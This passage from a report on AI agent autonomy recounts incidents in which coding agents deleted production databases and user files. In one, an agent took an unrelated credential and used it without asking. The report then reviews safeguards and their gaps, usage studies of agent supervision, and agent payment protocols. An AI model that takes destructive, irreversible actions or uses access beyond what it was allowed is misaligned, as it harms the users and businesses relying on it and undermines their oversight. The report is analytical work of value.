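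At first PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Stripe kept billing some newer customers who were no longer in the database. Railway then recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

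Later retellings are less dependable. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used an AWS key and then searched for the backups to delete them too. Neither Crane nor Railway describes this. Smith's article is based on an interview with the head of a company that sells protection for such credentials.

### The shadow database, July 2026

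On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a personal website within about ten minutes of starting work. Its developer was redesigning the site's pages comparing software tools. Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, published on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that the developer had connected the agent directly to the production database at the hosting company Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

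The agent did the damage with `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, older versions of Prisma may replay the project's past changes in a shadow database, a disposable copy that Prisma wipes before each run without asking. The agent supplied the production address as the shadow database, so Prisma erased production.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about tools. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated folder of changes, and two tables missing from that folder disappeared. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

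According to reports, the agent confused production with a test environment. The command fits that explanation, but the agent may instead have known which database it was using and not known that Prisma would wipe it. The only source for the incident is the developer's own Reddit post, in which the developer also complained that older, "dumb" models had never wiped the database. One accident cannot show that the newer model was more dangerous, but its greater capability evidently did not prevent this one.

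Similar accidents have happened with other models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password. The user had only a few active clients and had to recover the information by hand.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds, September 2026

Files on a developer's own computer can be as valuable as a production database if no other copy exists. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Tom's Hardware also reported that another developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion.

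The September case involved software for analysing historical stock options. The developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs and told it to leave the original files alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The first ten went well, and the eleventh was to refresh a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes.

An existing script could not refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the original project. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the count from the script's log:

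55,550 deleted files − 7,332 from the old mirror = 48,218 from the live project.

The script also damaged the project's Git history, which developers normally use to restore old versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that the sandbox does not work on Windows without an added Linux system.

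The agent told the developer to stop and read, and said it had broken something. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and make it worse, but Claude reported the damage promptly both here and in the July case. The September report still came too late to save anything, because the script had finished.

Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared. There is no published account of a recovery.

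### The Swedish television season, October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge* had given an AI agent access to the server with a season's finished episodes, and that the agent had deleted them. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI. The loss therefore probably does not belong on a list of agent accidents.

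TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error. She called the failed backup the main problem. The raw footage survived, but the production company has to edit the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, observes that her statement does not quite rule out AI involvement, and a person could indeed have used an agent and instructed it wrongly. But the only evidence that an agent was involved comes from unnamed sources, and Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports TV4's denial without qualification.

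### What incident lists can show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. It is hard to tell from this count how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many tasks they attempted. The accident rate would be about 1.9% if they attempted 10,000 tasks on live systems, but about 0.002% if they attempted ten million. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits when customers think such accidents are common.

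The number of accidents caused by agents could be higher or lower than reported. A company that loses data and restores it overnight has little reason to tell anyone, and some reports blame the wrong program. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly destroying uncommitted work, but later found that a tool of his own was still running and resetting the folder at regular intervals.

Lists are more useful for finding out how accidents happen. In the Terraform, shadow database and junction cases, the effect of a command depended on something outside its text: a state file, the role Prisma gave to an address, or a link on the disk. Reading the command more carefully would therefore not have been enough to predict the result. Madden concludes that these are failures of tools more than of agents. The case of the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume supports this conclusion. The PocketOS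 case fits it less well, because the agent also took a credential from an unrelated file and, without asking, used it for something nobody had requested.

### Routine use and controlled tests

Successful database work by agents rarely makes the news, but there is some evidence of its volume. When the software company Databricks announced in May 2025 that it was buying the database company Neon, it said that AI agents had created more than 80% of the databases on Neon. Creating a database is much safer than changing one, since a new database is empty, and many of these databases were probably for prototypes that nobody used for long. Still, the figure shows that agents were routinely creating databases before the Replit accident.

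The September case is a small example too. The agent completed ten jobs before the eleventh failed, so a developer who judged it by those ten would have had good reason to trust it with the next.

Researchers can calculate a failure rate from controlled tests because they know how many tasks they set. ITBench, which IBM researchers released in early 2025, tests whether agents can diagnose and repair faults in simulated computer systems. The best agents at the time resolved fewer than 15% of the outages. Models have improved greatly since, so that score is a poor guide to how an agent would perform in late 2026. Like a time horizon, the score does not separate harmful failures from harmless ones, so an agent that deletes the database scores the same as one that only fails to repair the outage.

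### Safeguards and their gaps

With a read-only credential, the database rejects a reset whatever the agent tries. The credential also rules out most repairs, because they require writing to the database, and it does not keep data private. Smith retells a case in which someone asked an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a login for a remote server, copied real personal information from production, and put it in a test database that the whole team could open. The restriction covers only that one credential, so if a stronger one is stored in another file, as at PocketOS, the agent can use it instead.

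Keeping test and production environments separate helps if their credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its token also worked in production. With Railway's new setup for connecting agents through MCP, users choose which projects an agent can reach, and Railway issues only short-lived tokens, so no permanent key has to stay on disk. An agent with access to an old key can still bypass these limits.

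Some tools now check whether they have the right database. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that identifies the version of its structure, and it blocks a planned change if the marker does not match the expected starting version. This would stop many changes meant for a different database, but not if test and production are at the same version, because the marker identifies a database's structure, not its owner.

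A transaction lets an agent try a change to the data before making it permanent. In SQL, the usual language for databases, the shop could remove inactive customers like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01';
ROLLBACK;
```

After the second line, the database reports how many rows it has deleted. If the engineer expected 300 and the database reports 1,000,000, `ROLLBACK` restores them all, while `COMMIT` would make the deletion final. The method depends on someone or something checking the number before the commit, but an agent can write all three lines at once, without waiting for the number. Some deletions also can't be rolled back. MySQL, for example, commits automatically when it deletes a table, and no database transaction can restore a deleted disk that held the database.

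Software can block certain commands. The scripts in cc-safe-setup stop Claude Code from running a list of known reset commands, and Prisma 8 can reject a `DELETE` that has no `WHERE` condition. These checks catch only the cases that their developers anticipated. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id > 0` has a condition and may still delete every row in the table. The cc-safe-setup scripts would not have stopped the July accident either, because their list includes Prisma's reset and push commands but not `migrate diff`.

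A database branch gives the agent its own copy of the data as it stood at one moment. Creating the branch is quick because it shares stored data with the original and saves only what changes. The agent can delete tables in the branch without affecting the original, and the engineer deletes the branch afterwards. But the branch may contain real customers' details, and a change that worked there still has to run on production, where the data may have changed since the branch was created.

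`terraform plan` previews everything Terraform would create or delete, and Railway can hold changes until someone has reviewed them. In Grigorev's case, the preview would have listed the older website's database, but someone would still have had to read it and recognise the name. This safeguard is weaker when an agent produces many plans a day or when other software approves them. The July accident also shows that a command meant to make a comparison can itself be destructive.

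A deletion delay gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. The delay lets people recover a deleted volume, but it doesn't help if an agent overwrites every customer's address in the database. Two days can also be too short to notice the loss of records that a business opens only at the end of the month.

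That leaves backups, which have to be stored where the agent's credentials do not work. Restoring a backup loses any changes made since it was taken. A shop with 2,400 orders a day loses up to 100 with hourly backups and up to 2,400 with nightly ones. An untested backup may not work, as TV4's production company discovered.

Copies of data in several locations can still depend on one provider. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, with no AI agent involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that Google's copies in other regions did not stop the deletion, but the fund recovered because it had a backup with another company. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway's service offline.

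## What usage records up to February 2026 show about autonomy in practice

Usage records partly show how often agents act and how closely people supervise them, which a list of accidents does not. Two studies from early 2026 analyse such records on a large scale. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, examined the tools that developers publish and install for agents, which shows how much the range of actions agents can take has grown. Anthropic examined how people use its Claude models as agents, which comes closer to measuring autonomy.

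### How Stein counted and classified the tools

Companies rarely publish records of what their agents do, but many developers publish their MCP servers. Stein collected and classified these in four steps:

1. A search covered GitHub repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, as well as a public registry called Smithery. It produced 73,338 candidates.
2. After the removal of duplicates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped documentation, unrelated code and servers that did not clearly describe their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.
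3. The same model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and matched it to a field of work in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. It also labelled each server as narrow or general-purpose.
4. Stein matched the servers with monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two public libraries of software packages. Counts were available for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools.

People with graduate degrees in machine learning then labelled samples of 100 tools or servers each, and Stein compared their labels with Claude's:

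| Label | Agreement with Claude | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Narrow or general-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Field of work | 78% | 0.32 |
| Ability to make payments | 83% | 0.42 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement between raters exceeds chance. It is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agree. For example, if chance would produce 60% agreement, actual agreement of 72% gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.3. By this standard, the labels are fairly dependable for action tools but much less dependable for general-purpose tools, so small changes in the general-purpose share mean little.

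### From reading to acting

Between November 2024 and February 2026, developers went from installing mostly tools that read or analyse data to installing mostly tools that change something.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| The same share for tools from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% | 50% |
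| Published tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Servers able to execute payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

Stein's summary for the institute's website starts the first series at 24% instead of 27%, a difference too small to affect the trend.

The growing share of action tools reflects what developers choose to install. Only 36% of published tools can act, while about half only read data. But some of the most popular servers let an agent control a web browser, as Microsoft's Playwright server does, or a whole computer. Among downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% involved the ability to act. Stein concludes that potentially consequential actions now happen mostly in the least controlled settings, such as the open web, and less through restricted connections to a single service.

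Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of the downloads. Most action tools support occupations where mistakes have moderate consequences, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than expected given its high stakes. Some tools manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones, but tools in high-stakes occupations usually handle the less critical tasks. For example, medical tools can process images but not authorise prescriptions.

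Agents also help build the tools that other agents use. Stein found traces of coding agents in the first month of work for 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true shares may be higher, because the method finds only labelled traces. A commercial detector of AI-written text flagged the documentation of 85 of 197 servers, and Stein's method had found traces in only 24 of those 85. The developers of some of the other 61 servers may have written the code themselves and used a chatbot only for the documentation.

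### Downloads are not calls

A download shows that someone installed a server, but not that an agent ever used it. A company that installs a fresh copy of the browser server on each of 1,000 temporary computers a day could add 1,000 downloads daily, while one that installs it once on a permanent machine adds a single download, even if its agent uses the browser all year. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers try, rather than which they rely on in routine work.

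The counts also leave out private tools, which companies build for their own systems, and many servers that agents reach over the internet without installing anything. Figures from Smithery, which include some of those remote servers, suggest that the download data overrepresent developers. IT tools make up about 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads.

Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has 15 tools that click or type and 5 that read pages, each installation counts as 75% action, even if the agent only reads. The rise from 27% to 65% is good evidence that agents *can* do more, but it does not show that 65% of what they do is action.

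On NPM, the 13 most popular servers account for 79% of the downloads, so mislabeling one of them could noticeably change a trend.

Nor do downloads measure autonomy, since an agent with a payment tool may still need a clerk's approval for every payment.

### Servers that can make payments

Financial regulators want early warning of agents that move money, and the UK AI Security Institute worked with the Bank of England on this part of the study. Stein had Claude place each server on a scale from 0 to 4:

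- **0:** no payment functions.
- **1:** reads information, such as a bank balance or an invoice.
- **2:** creates a payment link or request for someone else to complete.
- **3:** executes payments through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal.
- **4:** executes payments directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key it holds.

The online shop's refund tool would be at level 3. Stein calls these levels of autonomy, but in this report's terms they describe the action space, because a server's rating does not depend on whether a person approves the payments.

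The number of servers able to execute payments grew about 34-fold in 13 months, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in the total number of published tools. Payment servers make up about 8% of the servers in the study. Their growth is still important for regulators because many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrency transfers are irreversible. Researchers would need records from payment systems to find out how much money agents move, and Stein suggests tracking traces of newer systems such as the Agent Payments Protocol.

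### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic runs the models behind Claude Code, so it can observe what happens after installation. Its study measures turns, which start with a user's instruction and end when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user stops it. The study covers interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer who starts 50 turns a day would have a turn that long about once every 20 working days.

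Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Faster models and agents that divide a job among several helpers have shorter turns, even when nobody is supervising them more closely. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns, and Anthropic's data show only the combined effect of these factors.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic proposes two explanations: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

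### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. At first they check each command before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Later they let Claude work and step in when something looks wrong.

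Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more corrections. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a user who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake (32%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

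Anthropic argues from these patterns that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily improving safety. The argument is strongest for programming, where people can test the result and undo mistakes. It does not refute IMDA's narrower suggestion to require approval only at critical steps.

### Almost a million tool calls

Claude Code is mainly a programming product, so to study a wider range of agents, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Claude labelled each call using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

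| Label | Share | Calls in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or an approval rule | 80% | about 799,000 |
| A person involved in some way | 73% | about 729,000 |
| Irreversible | 0.8% | about 8,000 |
| Software engineering | nearly 50% | nearly 500,000 |

The share of irreversible actions is small, but it includes about 8,000 actions, such as emails to customers. If people were involved in these as often as in the rest, about 2,200 happened without human involvement.

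The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes found that a person was involved when none was. For example, an agent that moderates comments receives text written by people who are not supervising it. But supervision can also be missing from the records. If the shop's agent drafts refunds and a clerk checks them in another program, the calls may look unsupervised.

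People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones. One reason is that a person can approve three steps more easily than three hundred.

The sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose one agent fixes a bug with 100 reversible calls, and another handles a refund with three calls, the last of which is irreversible. One call in 103, or about 1%, is irreversible, but half of the tasks end with an irreversible call. The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks involve an irreversible step.

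### Crypto trades and production patches

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar calls:

| Group of calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Deploying fixes to production web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
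| Showing patients' medical records to users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Routine checks that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Trading scores lower for risk than repairing a website, possibly because a bad patch can break a service for all its customers, while a bad trade mainly hurts the trader. Another possible reason is that some of the trades may not be real. Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone executed them, and a trade with pretend money is harmless at any level of autonomy.

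The method also considers each call separately. An agent that loses an average of one dollar per trade loses 5,000 dollars over 5,000 trades, even if no single trade looks dangerous. The score of 2.2 is therefore poor evidence that an agent can safely trade unsupervised. The comparison suggests that people who deploy fixes to live systems keep closer control than people who set up trading agents, but Anthropic advises against reading the scores as precise measurements.

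Security tests distort the data on the riskiest groups even more. In Anthropic's published examples, calls that plant a hidden way to steal passwords and keys have the highest risk score, 6.0, and Anthropic believes many such calls come from people testing models.

### A single provider

All of these figures come from Anthropic, cover its own models, and rely on labels made by one of those models, Claude. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying records, so they checked Claude's labels against the company's internal data where they could. If the labels consistently omit a certain kind of risk, the averages will omit it too, however large the sample.

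Outside researchers can do little to check this. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use. In the paper's pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude, but Anthropic collected the data and shared only aggregate results.

### Surveys of companies that deploy agents

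A survey avoids some of these problems because it counts deployments instead of calls. In a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Stein, 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Eighty-six respondents had agents in use, and the researchers also interviewed 20 people in depth.

The survey also differs from Anthropic's sample on where agents are used. Of 69 respondents, who could name several fields, 48% had agents for technology and 44% for finance and banking. In Anthropic's sample, finance made up no more than a few percent of the calls. Both results can be true, since many banks may each run a small agent that makes few calls, while coding agents make thousands.

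Stein also cites an index of 67 deployed agent systems, about three quarters of which specialised in software engineering or computer use. Such an index counts each product once, regardless of how many people use it.

### Whether the person makes the decision

The label "a person involved" covers both careful review and a quick click. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of permission prompts. The rate may be high because most requests are reasonable, but Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

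Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how much people decide for themselves when an agent advises them. Fifty professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Some choices in the analysis had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

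Because the choice was random, the agent's preference could not have reflected which option was better. An analyst who accepts a reasonable suggestion has not necessarily made a mistake, but the record would show the analyst making a decision that the agent had largely determined. In the usage data, Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches. If users tend to pick whatever Claude recommends, those stops limit its autonomy less than they seem to.

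### The claim of unused autonomy

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It offers three pieces of evidence.

The gap between how long agents can work in tests and how long they work in practice may be smaller than it looks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh of that. But as Anthropic points out, METR's figure is the time a person needs, not the agent's running time. An agent four times as fast as a person would finish such a task in about 75 minutes, less than twice the length of that Claude Code turn.

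Users may also want better odds than 50%. For the hypothetical agent used earlier to explain the time horizon, the 80% horizon was a fifth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon at 50% becomes one hour at 80%, and the faster agent would complete that hour of work in 15 minutes. A 42-minute turn would then exceed what the agent does reliably. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that turns of this length could be either within or beyond what agents can do reliably. The median turn of 45 seconds doesn't show which is true, since many requests, such as a question about one file, need no more time than that.

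Anthropic also notes that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out. It infers that existing models could already do more than users asked of them. However, the published curve is a seven-day average, and users do not all switch to a new model on the same day, so sudden jumps would look gradual. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, observes that the longest turns recovered from their January dip when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, which suggests that new models do have an effect.

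The remaining evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention and better results can therefore go together, but the figures don't show that staff could have intervened less in August, because the models and the product improved in the meantime. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgment of which sessions succeeded.

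Other records suggest that caution is often justified. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, cites research by Baumann and colleagues on 6,000 sessions with command-line agents, in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits. Some of the rest may have been useful experiments, but users discard or rewrite much of what agents produce. The study also cites a finding by Tang and colleagues that developers rarely specify a task completely at the start and refine their requests as they go. Short turns may therefore reflect people working out what they want, and a more capable model would only partly change that.

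Usage records do not show what would have happened if a person had not intervened, so they can't replace a direct test that gives agents the same tasks with and without approvals and counts the harmful errors. The claim that agents could handle more autonomy than they are given is plausible for code in a repository with good tests, since a failed attempt does little harm. The records offer much less support for extending that claim to payments or live databases.

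### How the figures moved later in 2026

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It measured autonomy by who made each meaningful decision in a session, rather than by turn length. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In the yen price example, the employee would decide that yen amounts should have no decimals, and Claude would decide where in the code to fix this.

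Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. It averaged about 16 when it also made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of execution. It took about 12 actions per instruction from experts in the session's subject, compared with five for novices. This fits the February finding that experienced users grant more autonomy, but Claude rated expertise partly by how precise the user's instructions were, and a precise instruction may itself let an agent do more before it has to ask.

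Between October and April, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A larger share of sessions therefore involved the kind of work in which agents had damaged live systems.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides an outside check on turn lengths, using data from companies whose engineering work Jellyfish tracks. In spring 2026, the median turn lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure. The median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds because Jellyfish's formula adds one minute to every turn, so it cannot give a result below one minute.

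The 94-minute figure is harder to compare because it comes from a different group of users and includes time when the agent was idle. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and builds to finish, and another only checked something every ten minutes. Jellyfish also found that the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after its release, then settled near 90. This is further evidence against the idea that turn lengths rise smoothly regardless of new models.

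OpenAI's records show similar growth for its agent Codex. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report that active users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This figure counts requests, whether or not Codex completed them. The Next Web points out that the study has no data on whether the quality of the work improved, and that nobody outside OpenAI has verified its usage figures.

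Use has also spread beyond programming. By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% of them were knowledge workers outside software development, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. The February figure, which put software engineering at about half of all calls, covered only Claude and may now be out of date.

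Newer ways of working make some of the February measures less useful. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Three agents that each work for 20 minutes do an hour of work with little supervision, but turn-length data show only three ordinary turns. The auto-approval figures are also less useful because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a mode in which software assesses many of the actions that users used to approve. The studies of Claude Code also leave out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and agents are most likely to act on their own in them.

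## 2025 and 2026: agents that make payments

Stein's count of payment-capable servers shows that developers have tools for moving money. But before accepting an order from an unfamiliar agent, a merchant needs to know that the agent isn't run by a thief and that someone has agreed to pay. In 2025 and 2026, card networks and technology companies released several designs for checking this. The documented sums that agents move through them are still small.

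### How an agent pays

Suppose the online shop is running out of boxes for its lamps. The owner tells an agent to buy 200 of them from either of two suppliers by Friday, for at most 120 dollars. With a card, the purchase goes through five steps:

| Step | What happens | Is a person needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandate | The owner approves a spending mandate, a recorded authorisation that says what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. | Yes |
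| 2. Credential | The bank or card network issues a token, a substitute for the card number that only this agent can use. | Only to register the card |
| 3. Check | The agent sends its order, and the supplier's software checks the agent's identity and the mandate. | No |
| 4. Settlement | The bank approves the charge, and the supplier receives the money. | Only if the bank asks for confirmation |
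| 5. Record | The companies keep the mandate, the order and the payment details. | Only if someone disputes the payment |

The mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "agent": "purchasing-agent-01",
  "purpose": "200 cardboard boxes, 40 x 40 x 60 cm",
  "payees": ["Supplier A", "Supplier B"],
  "max_total": 12000,
  "currency": "USD",
  "expires": "2026-12-11"
}
```

The owner's device signs this text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent changed 12000 to 50000, the check would fail. Software can check that the amount, payee and date exactly match the order. The purpose is harder to check because it is written in ordinary words. For example, a box of the right size may still be too weak for a lamp.

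The supplier needs both checks in the third step because a genuine agent can exceed its instructions. Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement* explains that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links the user's instruction to what the agent did, separately from the agent's identity. Visa's *Agentic AI can enable businesses to transact with intelligence and confidence* says that agents can repeat small problems quickly because they run continuously. A mandate therefore needs a cap on total spending as well as a limit on each purchase.

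### Card tokens

Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce the same month. Both use the ordinary card system, so the bank can decline a charge and the cardholder can dispute it.

In October 2025 Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told analysts that the first agent payment had taken place on its network. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that U.S. Bank and Citibank cardholders could already use Agent Pay, and that Mastercard planned to add its other US banks in November and expand worldwide in early 2026.

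Many of Visa's announcements concern tests or single purchases. PYMNTS's *Visa and BBVA Show AI Agents Can Pay on Card Rails* describes the first phase of Visa's European programme, in which banks make agent payments in realistic test environments with selected merchants. Visa also completed agent payments in Hong Kong "in testing". In July 2026, Visa and the Chinese payment company Lianlian (2026) announced Greater China's first live business purchase by an agent, which bought a product sample. These cases show that the steps of an agent payment work together, but not how many customers want agents to make payments.

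### Google's signed mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 standardises the proof that a user authorised a purchase but does not prescribe a payment method.

AP2's original design lets the user give permission in two ways. If the shop's owner is present, she can sign a cart mandate, which covers the exact boxes at the exact price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs an intent mandate with her conditions, as in the example above. A separate payment mandate shows the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

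Any developer can use AP2. Whether a buyer can reverse an AP2 payment depends on the payment method. Buyers can dispute card payments, but usually not stablecoin payments. Hodge (2026) still calls AP2 an emerging standard in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. There is no public record from which outsiders could count AP2 payments.

### Buying inside ChatGPT

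OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), also in September 2025. It connects an AI assistant to a merchant's checkout so a user can buy something without leaving the conversation. OpenAI used it for Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, which began with US users and sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. Stripe supplied a payment token limited to one merchant and a maximum amount. The user confirmed every purchase, and the merchant handled delivery and returns, so the user could ask for a refund or dispute the card charge.

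In March 2026 OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. The company let merchants use their own checkouts instead and focused on helping users find products. Merchants and developers can still use the protocol elsewhere.

This setback is weak evidence that shoppers reject buying through an agent. The assistant also needed accurate stock, delivery and tax information from every shop, and gathering it can delay a service regardless of demand. OpenAI is still involved in payments. In 2026 it partnered with Visa in a deal that lets agents buy online with users' permission, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026).

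### x402: a price in reply to a web request

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released x402 in May 2025. It uses a status code, 402 "Payment Required", that the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. An agent that wants an exchange rate from a paid service would proceed as follows:

1. The agent requests the rate.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price, such as one cent.
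3. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation for that amount.
4. A facilitator, a service that handles the payment, checks the signature, posts the transfer to a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the rate.

The money is nearly always a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Hodge finds that one stablecoin, USDC, accounts for 99.6% of the value. Anyone with a wallet, which holds the keys to such tokens, can use x402 without opening an account with each seller. The protocol has no step for human review, although a developer can make the agent ask a person before it signs a payment.

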